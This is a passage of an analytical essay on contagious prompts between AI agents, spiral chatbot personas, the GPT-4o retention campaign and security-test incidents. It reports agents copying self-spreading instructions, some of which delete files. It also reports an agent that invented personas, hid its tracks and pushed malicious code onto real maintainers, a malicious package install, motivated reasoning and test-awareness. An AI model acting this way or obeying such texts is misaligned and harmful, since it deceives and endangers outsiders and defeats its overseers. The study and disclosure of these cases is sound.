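The idea spread much less when the first agent could message only one teammate, who then had to persuade the rest. Some of these go-betweens succeeded, but most attempts failed at this second step. In the fully connected team, then, the first agent probably caused most of the spread directly. Most sharing online likewise ends within one step of the person who starts it. The comparison is slightly biased against the one-contact setup, because the researchers had selected the wordings in teams where everyone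 could talk to everyone.

### A chain of brief meetings

The second setting tested longer chains. An infected agent met a clean one, and they could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation but kept the files on each agent's computer. One of those files described the agent's character and goals, and the agent received its contents automatically every time it started. If the clean agent had become infected, the researchers sent it to meet the next clean one.

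As in the simple model, an idea keeps growing only if R is above 1. So if each meeting has a probability *p* of infecting the clean agent, each infected agent has to meet more than 1 ÷ *p* clean ones.

The ideologies from the first setting did poorly here, so the researchers developed new versions. Some of these lasted ten steps with their content mostly intact. Others spread just as well, but their content changed. A call for AI rights became a general practice of taking other minds seriously, and a case for American dominance became a remark about the type of computer the agents were running on. Counting infected agents alone would not have revealed these changes. Papadopoulos and colleagues say that retelling often moved a message towards something the agents found more acceptable, which closely resembles Sperber's account of how people change what they pass on.

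The researchers also tested four texts that asked agents to take specific actions, ranging from saving a short advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. Most agents copied these texts word for word, so the content lasted better than the ideologies did. 量子位's *啧，A社实验在Agent之间传播“思维病毒* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, gives the infection rates over five steps for the two models the researchers studied most. The table shows these rates alongside the coding team's results.

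| Model | AI supremacy in the coding team | Specific actions in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | 62% to 81% infected at each step |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | 43% to 61% infected at each step |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | About as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

Even at the lowest of these rates, an infected agent that met three clean ones would infect more than one on average. But the researchers chose the first two models partly because they were easy to infect, and refined the texts against them. Stronger models tended to resist better, though GPT-5.4 was an exception. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the text was already in their own files, and warned the other agent.

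Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected every harmful ideology in the chain, but it deleted files when the text made deleting them look useful. Its resistance seems to have depended on recognising the harm, a weakness it shares with people who are deceived into helping.

The spread also depended on where an agent stored the idea. Agents that put it in the file they received each time they started infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. Those that saved it elsewhere succeeded in only 17%, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. Giving agents programming tasks also reduced the spread, because infected agents focused on the work and didn't try to spread the idea.

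The researchers then ran the four action texts through 20 steps in which only the file of character and goals could carry them forward. All four survived, and altered versions of two spread better than the originals.

### A short warning

A warning of a few sentences stopped the spread of the action texts completely. The warning said that some ideas try to spread themselves, and that agents should refuse any message that asks them to do something and to pass the message on. In many cases, a warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the idea from its files.

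The researchers then tried to get round the warning. They tested more than 150 texts over 15 rounds of revision on agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got beyond the first new agent. All the successful texts in the study openly asked to be passed on, which is what the warning describes, and the researchers accept that a more sophisticated approach could still work.

### The "viral persona"

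Many of the texts, especially the ideological ones, had a similar style whatever their subject. Common themes were consciousness, surviving the loss of memory and "resonance", often described in the language of science fiction. The researchers call this style a viral persona. Similar language has appeared in chatbot personas that users spread.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* suggests that such themes may be inherently better at spreading between AI systems. The study gives only limited support to this. When the researchers asked the same language model for new texts without selecting among them, 96% mentioned consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of the texts that had survived selection. Talk of a great coming unity appeared in 50% of the unselected texts but only 14% of the survivors. Most of the style therefore seems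 to come from what language models write when asked for a self-spreading idea.

The persona may still help ideas spread a little. Harmful ideologies usually spread less well after the researchers removed the themes, but some texts without them did well. In another experiment, the researchers strengthened a pattern corresponding to the persona inside two models, and both messaged other agents more often. According to 量子位, one model's rate rose from almost zero to about 80%. But the texts used to find this pattern may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the idea, and the researchers say this alone could explain the result.

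### How large the risk is

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses "pose a real but currently limited risk". The viruses are expensive to develop, often fail on a different model and are easy to defend against. There is usually also a simpler method. For example, on a social network where any post can reach any agent, someone could flood the site with automated posts.

Their attempts in more realistic conditions support this conclusion. They built a small copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and couldn't find a text that spread through its posts to a second new agent. Their only partial success relied on a program to copy the text. They also searched about 700,000 real Moltbook posts from before mid-March 2026 and found some 2,000 that looked like attempts to start a text spreading between agents. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posted at identical intervals,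 and a few other agents did as they asked. Nearly everyone else stopped when the seven accounts did.

The researchers think the risk could grow as companies give more agents specialised jobs. An outsider might then have to go through several agents to reach one with important permissions. If many agents were infected, the company might have to reset them all at once, because any it missed could reinfect the rest.

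### Agents and people as carriers

The warning's protective effect is the study's most encouraging result, but also the one least likely to hold for people. A company can add a one-paragraph warning to the instructions that every agent it runs receives each time it starts, but people miss or forget warnings.

Agents are probably also more vulnerable than people because they share weaknesses. Two copies of a model have had identical training, so a text that works on one will often work on the other. People differ far more in what they know and whom they trust, so a message that convinces one reader may seem absurd to another. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the attacks in *Prompt Infection* spread more efficiently as the number of agents grew.

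Because the agents share these weaknesses, the researchers could also rehearse by testing text after text on copies of a model, and no agent could warn the next. With real people, every attempt would risk someone reporting it. A superintelligence might rehearse on simulated people instead, but nobody knows how closely a simulation would have to match a real audience for the results to be useful.

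People also have memories and can talk to outsiders, whereas a clean agent in the chain began with almost no memory and could consult only the agent trying to infect it. A person who notices that a friend has started to sound strange can ask someone else about it. A warned partner talked some agents out of an idea, which suggests that one sceptical outsider can make a considerable difference.

Some of the findings match what we know about people, such as the way messages drift towards what their carriers like. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models learn from human writing and may just be imitating how people pass things on. We can infer almost nothing about people from the infection rates, because developers train these models to be helpful and follow instructions, and because the agents, unlike people, learn who they are from a file that a stranger can edit.

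### Chains that include both

A person can also carry an idea between AIs by pasting text from one chatbot into another. The text arrives word for word, even if the person doesn't believe it or read it closely. They can also take it where an agent couldn't, such as from one company's chatbot to another's. The second chatbot may then adopt the idea and encourage the next person to pass it on, which is the part people are worst at.

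The chatbot might also trust text more when a user pastes it in, because the chatbot is supposed to help that user. Agents in the study were much less likely to adopt an idea when they thought they were on a social network, so the apparent source matters. The experiments didn't test pasted text, and a warning might work just as well there.

The main obstacle is finding enough people willing to carry the text. An ordinary chatbot conversation has only one user, who would have to take the text to a chatbot that somebody else uses. If chatbots adopted it as often as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the chain, each user would have to bring it to an average of between 1.2 and 2.3 other people's chatbots for R to exceed 1. Most people would bring it to none. A user who posted it publicly could make up for many who did nothing, and paying people might also help. Clark (2026), in *Import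 AI 443*, asks what will happen when agents on a site like Moltbook start offering people money for tasks.

An idea may already have spread through both people and AI agents on Moltbook. Crustafarianism, a religion for agents, was the only idea there that seemed to outlast its main promoter, at least briefly. It was also popular among people online, and Papadopoulos and colleagues think some of its spread may have come from people who took an interest in its website and then involved their agents.

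People could also spread whole agents this way. *Personality self-replicators* (2026) points out that some agents consist of a few text files and free software that sends requests to a language model. Copying such an agent is much easier than copying the model, so a user who liked one could easily pass it to a friend.

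## Chatbot personas and messages that users passed on

Outside the laboratory, people have already passed texts from one chatbot to another. In 2025, Reddit users began posting long mystical messages on behalf of chatbot personas, which are stable characters that chatbots take on in conversation. These personas claimed to be conscious, and some of the messages were meant to make other people's chatbots take on similar personas. Adele Lopez (2025) called these characters spiral personas in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, because they wrote so much about spirals.

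### What Lopez found

Lopez wanted to know what chatbots were doing with people who had lost touch with reality while using them. She looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, and did it all by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. She soon concluded that psychosis was the exception among these users, and that a larger group was behaving oddly in very similar ways.

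Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and only a few from then until the end of March. At the start of April, many users of GPT-4o began reporting that their AI had "awakened". In May, a typical user introduced the persona on Reddit with a manifesto that the AI had written. Projects followed in June, and by July some accounts posted almost nothing written by a person. Activity declined in August, after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This timeline is a composite. Lopez says that the timing varied a lot and that she ordered the stages partly to tell the story.

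She mainly suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March caused the jump in April. Users also credited a feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, but it arrived on 10 April, slightly too late to explain the jump. The unusually flattering version that people often blame came out even later.

The users' projects took several forms:

- Some posted "seeds", which are short prompts meant to awaken a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time.
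- Some saved "spores", which are longer descriptions of one persona that let the user restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. Most people kept these for themselves, but a few shared them widely.
- Some wrote manifestos or set up websites and discussion groups. Many of the manifestos were openly intended to end up in the training data of future models.
- Some campaigned for AI rights, especially a right to memory from one chat to the next.

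It is unclear how many users went this far. Lopez's 2025 post calls projects "a very consistent development" but gives no percentage. In *Parasitic AI*, an article she wrote for the non-profit CivAI in March 2026, she puts the share at about 30%. She also gives that number in the comments on her 2025 post, but as a guess at how many of the accounts were new. Only the 2026 figure measures projects, and it suggests that most users never started one.

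By September 2025, Lopez had recorded 115 cases. She guessed, with little confidence, that there were 2,000 to 10,000 in total. ChatGPT had about 800 million users, so that would be between one in 400,000 and one in 80,000 of them. One commenter replied that most people never post online. If people with spiral personas were no more likely to post than anyone else, there could be more than a million of them.

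### Whether the personas spread from user to user

Most of the personas probably didn't come from another user, although the seeds make them look contagious. According to CivAI's article, the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously, without a seed.

This allows a rough estimate of R. In the simple model, the share of all cases that came from an earlier case equals R when R is below 1. If more than half of the personas appeared spontaneously, R was below one half. R could be higher, because users may have forgotten a seed or picked up the idea from posts.

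Little seems likely to have spread through these communities. In the comments on her post, Lopez says many of the discussion groups had about ten subscribers, with only the founder posting. Users were absorbed in their own AI and rarely wrote about anyone else's.

So the growth seems to have come mostly from OpenAI changing a model that hundreds of millions of people used, rather than from users passing the persona to each other. A tiny fraction of those people got a spiral persona. An AI that wanted to spread a persona would gain far more from influencing an update like that than from persuading users to post seeds.

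### Self-promotion or flattery

Lopez thinks the persona, rather than the language model producing it, behaves like an agent. Her main reason is that users could move a persona from GPT-4o to Gemini, Claude or another model, often at the AI's suggestion. She calls a persona parasitic if it harms its user while getting copied. Like a tapeworm, a persona can spread without planning to, and she thinks the behaviour that spread these personas most likely arose largely by accident.

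Lopez also takes seriously explanations in which the personas act more deliberately. People with very different interests posted about the same themes, and many of them seemed unlikely to start such a project. In one public exchange, two personas switched to a computer encoding that their users probably couldn't read. Lopez decoded the messages and found rules against violence. According to CivAI's article, a later message set out how often to post on several websites and what jobs to give new recruits.

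That message is the closest thing to a strategy in Lopez's evidence. But language models readily write plans for anything, including fictional wars and kingdoms. The plan would count as strategy only if it guided what happened next, and there is no sign that anyone followed it or that the AIs revised it based on what worked. Lopez herself found the personas' plans for replacing civilisation silly and not very realistic.

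A simpler explanation is that chatbots flattered people who were ready to believe them. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) traces chatbots' tendency to please users to post-training, when developers shape the behavior of a model that has already learned to predict text. According to Lopez, the people most likely to be affected were heavy users of psychedelics or cannabis, people with a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and people interested in mysticism. A chatbot that tries to please will probably act like a conscious AI for someone who hopes to meet one. The few personas that opposed the Spiral seemed to be copying their users' opinions, which also fits this explanation.

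CivAI's article quotes a user who spent six months believing that an AI might be conscious. A newer model then challenged the story, and the user asked ChatGPT whether any of it had been real. ChatGPT answered that it had been trying to please. Lopez points out that this answer may also have been flattery, since by then the user wanted to hear it.

Public posts rarely show whether the user or the chatbot suggested an idea, and Lopez found few full transcripts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives better evidence because it examines the conversations themselves. In one case, the idea came from the user, who asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several conversations and kept improving it. The chatbot then exaggerated the results, claiming that the message had caused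 "emergent behavior".

In another, more worrying conversation from the logs, a user brought the chatbot articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence that it wasn't conscious. The chatbot dismissed all the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something secret. Friends are one of the main protections against a persuasive AI, but this user believed the chatbot over the people they knew.

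### What the users believed

The most detailed criticism in the comments on Lopez's post is that she says very little about the users' beliefs and choices. The commenter compares this to describing Christianity as a strange text that makes its hosts build large halls and read it aloud to each other, without mentioning that Christians think it is true. Someone who believes that a conscious being needs help has an ordinary reason to post odd messages on Reddit, and even if the belief is wrong, the behaviour is closer to misguided charity than to infection.

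Another commenter replied that texts claiming to come from a conscious AI would spread better whether or not the claim was true, so the details of belief don't matter. The critic answered that this is itself a theory about psychology, namely that people care about suffering minds and will act to help them. Without such a theory, nobody can predict which texts will spread.

Lopez replied that she hadn't wanted to expose or psychoanalyse strangers. It seemed to her that many users felt hopeful and special, partly because the AI had told them they were. She added that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host is happy. Her answer is reasonable about harm, but it doesn't explain why people passed the texts on. When another commenter asked for evidence that most cases were harmful, she agreed that she might have overstated this, and she edited the post.

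I think the critic is right on the most important point. If people spread the messages out of sympathy for an AI, this is good evidence that sympathy can get a small number of people to do hours of unpaid work. It would be much weaker evidence about whether an AI could get them to do something they had no reason to want. Interviews with the users would help settle this.

The decline after August 2025 fits the flattery explanation, because a persona that could sustain itself should have survived on other models. CivAI's article reports that about half of the accounts Lopez tracked had stopped posting this kind of material. But people often give up hobbies, and she had no comparison group. Some users also regained access to GPT-4o within days, so its removal was an imperfect test.

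### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but soon restored it as an optional older model because its users campaigned for it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the episode as a sign of how an AI might gain supporters.

Two studies of posts with the campaign's hashtag show what its supporters said they wanted. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to refer to users' rights.

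Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered a longer period, up to March 2026, and used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. About 23,000 of them gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% said nothing else was as good. Each post could count towards two categories.

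People might give the same reasons for saving a favourite radio programme. The model could still have influenced them, since people can't always tell where their feelings came from. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to emotions can lead its users to oppose its retirement. But this could happen without the model having any aim of its own. Developers train a chatbot to be pleasant company, and people who become fond of it object when the developers retire it.

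GPT-4o wrote some of the campaign's messages. CivAI's article quotes an OpenAI employee who received private messages asking for the model's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o". People who use a chatbot for all their writing would naturally use it for a complaint too, so the messages don't show whether the model or the user had the idea of sending them.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Wu found that the campaign's posting peaked around that date, but this time the company didn't give way. The first protest had therefore kept the model available for about six more months. The memetic cocoon scenario requires supporters who can deter a shutdown, and GPT-4o's supporters ultimately couldn't. A superintelligence might win over more people, or more powerful ones.

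### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is the clearest case of a chatbot's jokes bringing in money. It posted on X (formerly Twitter), where it joked about wanting money and promoted a mock religion based on a crude internet meme. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency named after the mock religion, and the chatbot endorsed it. Within weeks the coins were briefly worth more than $1 billion in total. That figure is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so it is far more than buyers had paid.

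The chatbot's human operator, Andy Ayrey, did much of the work. He trained it on material that included his own earlier experiments with AI conversations, where the mock religion began. He ran its account, reportedly approved its posts before they appeared, and managed its money. Andreessen knew he was dealing with a chatbot and the person behind it. The stranger who made the coin had their own reasons, and most buyers presumably hoped the price would rise.

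The joke spread widely, and people acted on it. But the chatbot had little to do with turning attention into money, and it couldn't have spent the money without Ayrey. The case is also one lucky success among a great many joke accounts that earned nothing. Still, it suggests that an AI wouldn't always have to deceive people to get money from them, because some will pay to take part in a story they know is absurd.

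### Why the themes are so similar

One commenter on Lopez's post lists Truth Terminal among the possible ancestors of the spiral personas. It is unclear whether the personas inherited their themes or kept inventing them. They wrote about recursion, awakening, self-awareness and an "ache" that seemed to mean losing their memory between chats. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) finds the same themes, along with mirrors, portals and hidden patterns, in many online communities interested in AI consciousness. The "viral persona" in the laboratory experiments had similar interests.

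Other evidence also suggests that most of that persona's style came from the language models themselves. CivAI's article says Anthropic observed that copies of its model Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into mysticism when they talked to each other, and in one case filled a message with spirals, without any user passing anything on. Commenters on Lopez's post say that another Claude model of the same generation had probably finished learning from the internet before April 2025, so it is unlikely to have picked up the style from the Reddit boom. Lopez also came across users who were upset that somebody else had "stolen" the insights they had reached with their AI, though both people had most likely reached the same ideas separately.

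A commenter compares the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. A prion passes on very little information because the other proteins could already take that shape. If seeds work like this, they only trigger something the model was already inclined to do.

That would make seeds much less useful to an AI with a particular goal. A seed could get many chatbots to talk about spirals, but it couldn't easily get them to do something they had no tendency to do.

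Training data might be a better way to pass on something specific. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* describes a test in which academics invented an eye condition in 2024 and posted two obviously bogus papers about it. Chatbots later told people that the condition was real. A few documents may be enough when nothing else on the internet contradicts them. Changing how a model behaves in general would probably take far more. Developers can also remove the documents they find, as Lopez recommends for spiral texts.

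### Selection and strategy

Chain letters show how a text can become good at spreading without anyone planning it. Letters that ask for copies tend to get copied, and changes that make a letter more appealing survive, even if they began as mistakes. Some commenters on Lopez's post think the seeds work the same way.

Selection can also mislead anyone who studies only the messages people post. Suppose chatbots write a million messages, and 1,000 of them include a request to share the message. Users post 10% of those 1,000 but only 0.01% of the rest, so about 100 of each kind end up online. Half of the public messages then include the request, compared with one in 1,000 of the originals. To a researcher reading Reddit, the chatbots would seem determined to spread themselves, but the requests would be common there almost entirely because of what users chose to post.

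A 2026 post on LessWrong used parasitology to work out what should happen if selection of this kind is strong:

- Within about a year, the personas should split into types suited to different ways of spreading, such as some that keep one user for a long time and others that burn out quickly.
- Features that help a persona spread, such as asking for continuity, should last, while decoration such as spirals should change more easily.
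- If companies try to suppress the personas, versions that are harder to detect should appear within months.
- Very mild and very harmful cases should both persist, with fewer in between.

According to the post, it will count against strong selection if the personas still look much the same in late 2026, although selection might not have enough time to work with so few users. This is a real problem for the test if the number of users has been falling since August 2025.

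Its most useful point is that a persona's intentions are separate from its success at spreading. An entirely friendly persona can still belong to a pattern that spreads aggressively and harms people, and a chatbot could write plans for world domination that nobody passes on.

Selection could still help an AI that does plan. Lopez worries that future models will learn from the GPT-4o campaign that devoted users can bring a model back, though they will presumably also learn that OpenAI retired GPT-4o six months later. A model that used this history to win supporters would be acting strategically, even though the original campaign may have needed no strategy from GPT-4o.

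To tell a system with a goal from a text that has merely survived selection, researchers would need to see what happens when a message fails. The text would stay the same until somebody changed it. A system with a goal would try something else, perhaps a different story or a different person, and would keep working towards the same result even when its users wanted a different one. Counting the people who pass a message on isn't enough, because a chain letter and a carefully planned campaign could reach the same number.

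## AI agents that tried to get malicious code accepted by people

In July 2026, an AI agent working on an exercise for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, offered malicious code to the maintainer of a public software project. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise and refused the code. The agent then invented several people and had them argue that the code was safe, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

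### What happened in AISI's exercise

UK AISI measures how well AI models can attack computers by giving an agent a simulated network and asking it to find a protected piece of data there. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one such exercise with seven models. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond what AISI intended.

Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations can use, took 17 of those actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Counting runs is more informative than counting actions, because most of the actions came from one agent's long effort. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms this figure. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the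 other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to see the most the models could do. It also let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools, and nobody told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise within its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes did so even when they had everything they needed.

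### How people stopped it

In the most serious run, the agent turned to outsiders only after its first methods failed. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), it noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a website where programmers publish and review code. It then wrongly assumed that a stranger's project there was part of the exercise.

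The agent looked up the people who ran the project, submitted its code and used its invented identities to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer still refused to accept the code. A member of the public also suspected it and opened it only in a sealed environment for examining dangerous programs. Infobae reports that the maintainer refused a second time and that the run ended because it reached its time limit.

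UK AISI's staff noticed the unsanctioned actions on 28 July, when a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The first of these actions dated from 25 July, so for up to three days the main protection was the caution of strangers who didn't know they were involved. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

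The maintainer had an advantage over most people who face a persuasive AI, because a maintainer can ignore the arguments and read the code. Participants in the debating experiments had to judge policy arguments that they couldn't easily check during a chat. Support from several enthusiastic users doesn't make up for code that looks wrong, and a sudden crowd of supporters may itself be suspicious. The agent was also in a hurry, unlike the XZ Utils attackers, who took years to earn a maintainer's trust.

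Still, one refusal is very weak evidence about maintainers in general. Even if half of them would have approved the code, there would have been a 50% chance of a refusal in this case. The case is much better evidence about what the agent would try than about how people would respond.

The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code, and it planted instructions for other AI systems to follow. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents picked up what it had left. This was the only spread in the incident, and it went from agent to agent through a public website, without any person choosing to pass anything on.

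### How much weight the incident can bear

UK AISI asks readers to interpret the incident cautiously because it involved a small number of events under unusual conditions, and the models weren't on sale in the form AISI tested. The institute had searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

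Some critics suspect that the affair was staged. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two suspected motives. AI companies may want to show off how powerful their models are, or they may want regulations that would stifle open-source competitors. The security expert Bruce Schneier says the idea that companies set up their models to fail makes no sense to him. The details of this case support him, since AISI doesn't sell models, the mistakes it disclosed were partly its own, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules.

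Almost everything known about the agents' reasoning comes from AISI and the companies whose models it tested, which is a better reason for caution. AISI has been sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so that METR can do its own review of the incident.

### The package that 15 systems installed

Mythos 5 had more success in one of Anthropic's own exercises. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. After several setbacks, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems outside the exercise installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

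This was a supply-chain attack followed by a break-in, so it combined indirect and direct action. It isn't clear how much people contributed to the supply-chain attack. Security companies often download and run new packages automatically to check them, and the database belonged to a security company, so some of the installations may have involved no human decision. If so, the case shows that malware can get installed without anyone being persuaded, but it provides little evidence about human judgement.

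Anthropic discovered the break-in only afterwards, when it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access. Its September 2026 assessment describes that incident and three others, in which Claude models broke into outside systems themselves. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The incidents were a tiny share of the transcripts searched, but few of those transcripts came from an agent with a hard security task, an open internet connection and its filters switched off. In AISI's exercise, which combined all three conditions, about one Mythos 5 run in five went wrong.

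### Whether the model knew the targets were real

In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. The models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. By September the company had withdrawn this explanation and accepted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

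Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of what the agent had seen, without the rest of the context, and the copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The model stopped when they gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet, but weaker evidence barely affected its behavior.

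AISI found a similar pattern in its own case. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, in 83% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the maintainer's profile mentioned AI coding tools, though many real programmers use them and say so. Every bad argument supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. If the model had merely been careless, some of its mistakes should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

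Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training caused it by rewarding models for reaching whatever conclusion helps them finish a task. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which is evidence against a simple version of that theory. Anthropic hasn't identified a single cause, and AISI had no access to the records that might settle the question.

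### Replaying the decision

Both organisations also reran the agent from points in the original transcript to see what would have changed its behaviour. AISI's reruns used a simulated internet.

In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 started the attack on the project in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae reports that the rate fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn of possible harm to real people. But once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 abandoned it in 2% of replays, and adding explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%. Anthropic calls the effect "momentum", because the agent treated its own progress notes as proof that its approach was acceptable.

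AISI started its replays when the agent was about to submit its code. An agent that works for days periodically writes itself a summary and continues from that, so the researchers could add facts to the summary and see what the agent did next. The added facts made it increasingly clear that the maintainer was a real person who wasn't part of the exercise. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that going ahead would be harmful and out of bounds. With 16 added, it still went ahead in all 25 replays, although AISI also counted preparing for the attack as going ahead.

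A plain instruction not to attack worked much better. When Järviniemi and colleagues added one to the 16 facts, the agent continued in only three of 25 replays. At that stage, facts about harm alone changed the model's answers but not its actions. This is fairly encouraging for anyone who is watching an agent and can give it orders, but it wouldn't have helped the maintainer, who could only have told the agent that he or she was real.

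Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would hurt a real person. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5) showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

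### Whether newer models are better or recognise the test

AISI also wrote 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic simulated its PyPI incident. The table shows these results alongside those from the replay of AISI's incident.

| Test | What counted | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of AISI's incident, as reported by Kumari | Starting the attack | 83% | 0% to 13% for three models |
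| Copy of the PyPI incident, by Anthropic | A severely harmful action | About 80% | About 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 100 simulated exercises, by Järviniemi and colleagues | Trying to deliver malicious code | 60% | 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 |

Mythos 5 had the worst results in all three tests. The newer models' results were much less consistent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's copy, but tried to deliver malicious code in 1% or fewer of AISI's exercises. The tests counted different things, so the rates needn't match, but the gap is too large for any of the tests to serve as a general measure of how often a model would attack an outsider.

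XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. Anthropic credits changes in training. It found that adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate.

AISI isn't convinced, because the newer models were also much better at noticing that they were being tested, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs, while later Anthropic models raised it far more often.

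Both explanations could be true. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning, since the researchers changed the training and saw the effect. It doesn't show how much of the improvement in AISI's exercises came from that change, and AISI's caution seems right until someone can compare the models in a setting that none of them recognises as a test. Anthropic also doesn't claim to know how the newer models would behave on the real internet, because in its copy of the incident they took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

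Opus 5 and most of the other newer models usually stopped because they considered the attack harmful or outside the exercise. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, since a more capable model with the same attitude might have overcome the obstacle.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

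AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with these exercises in September 2026, before its release, again with the safety filters off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The October figures in the table are slightly higher for both models.

Astra's results are harder to interpret than Mythos 5's. In 89% of runs, Astra correctly said that its tool results were fabricated, so its attacks don't show that it would attack real people. But the attacks went beyond its instructions even if it was treating the task as a game, and Mythos 5 had made a similar claim about people who were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. That is a sensible precaution, but 29.2% is still not an estimate of what Astra would do outside a simulation.

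The people in these exercises were simulated too, so the results show how often a model attempts an attack but not whether it would work on real people.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer's reputation

In February 2026, a few months before AISI's incident, an AI agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing graphs in Python. There was no sign that the code was malicious. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the maintainers had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of guarding his status.

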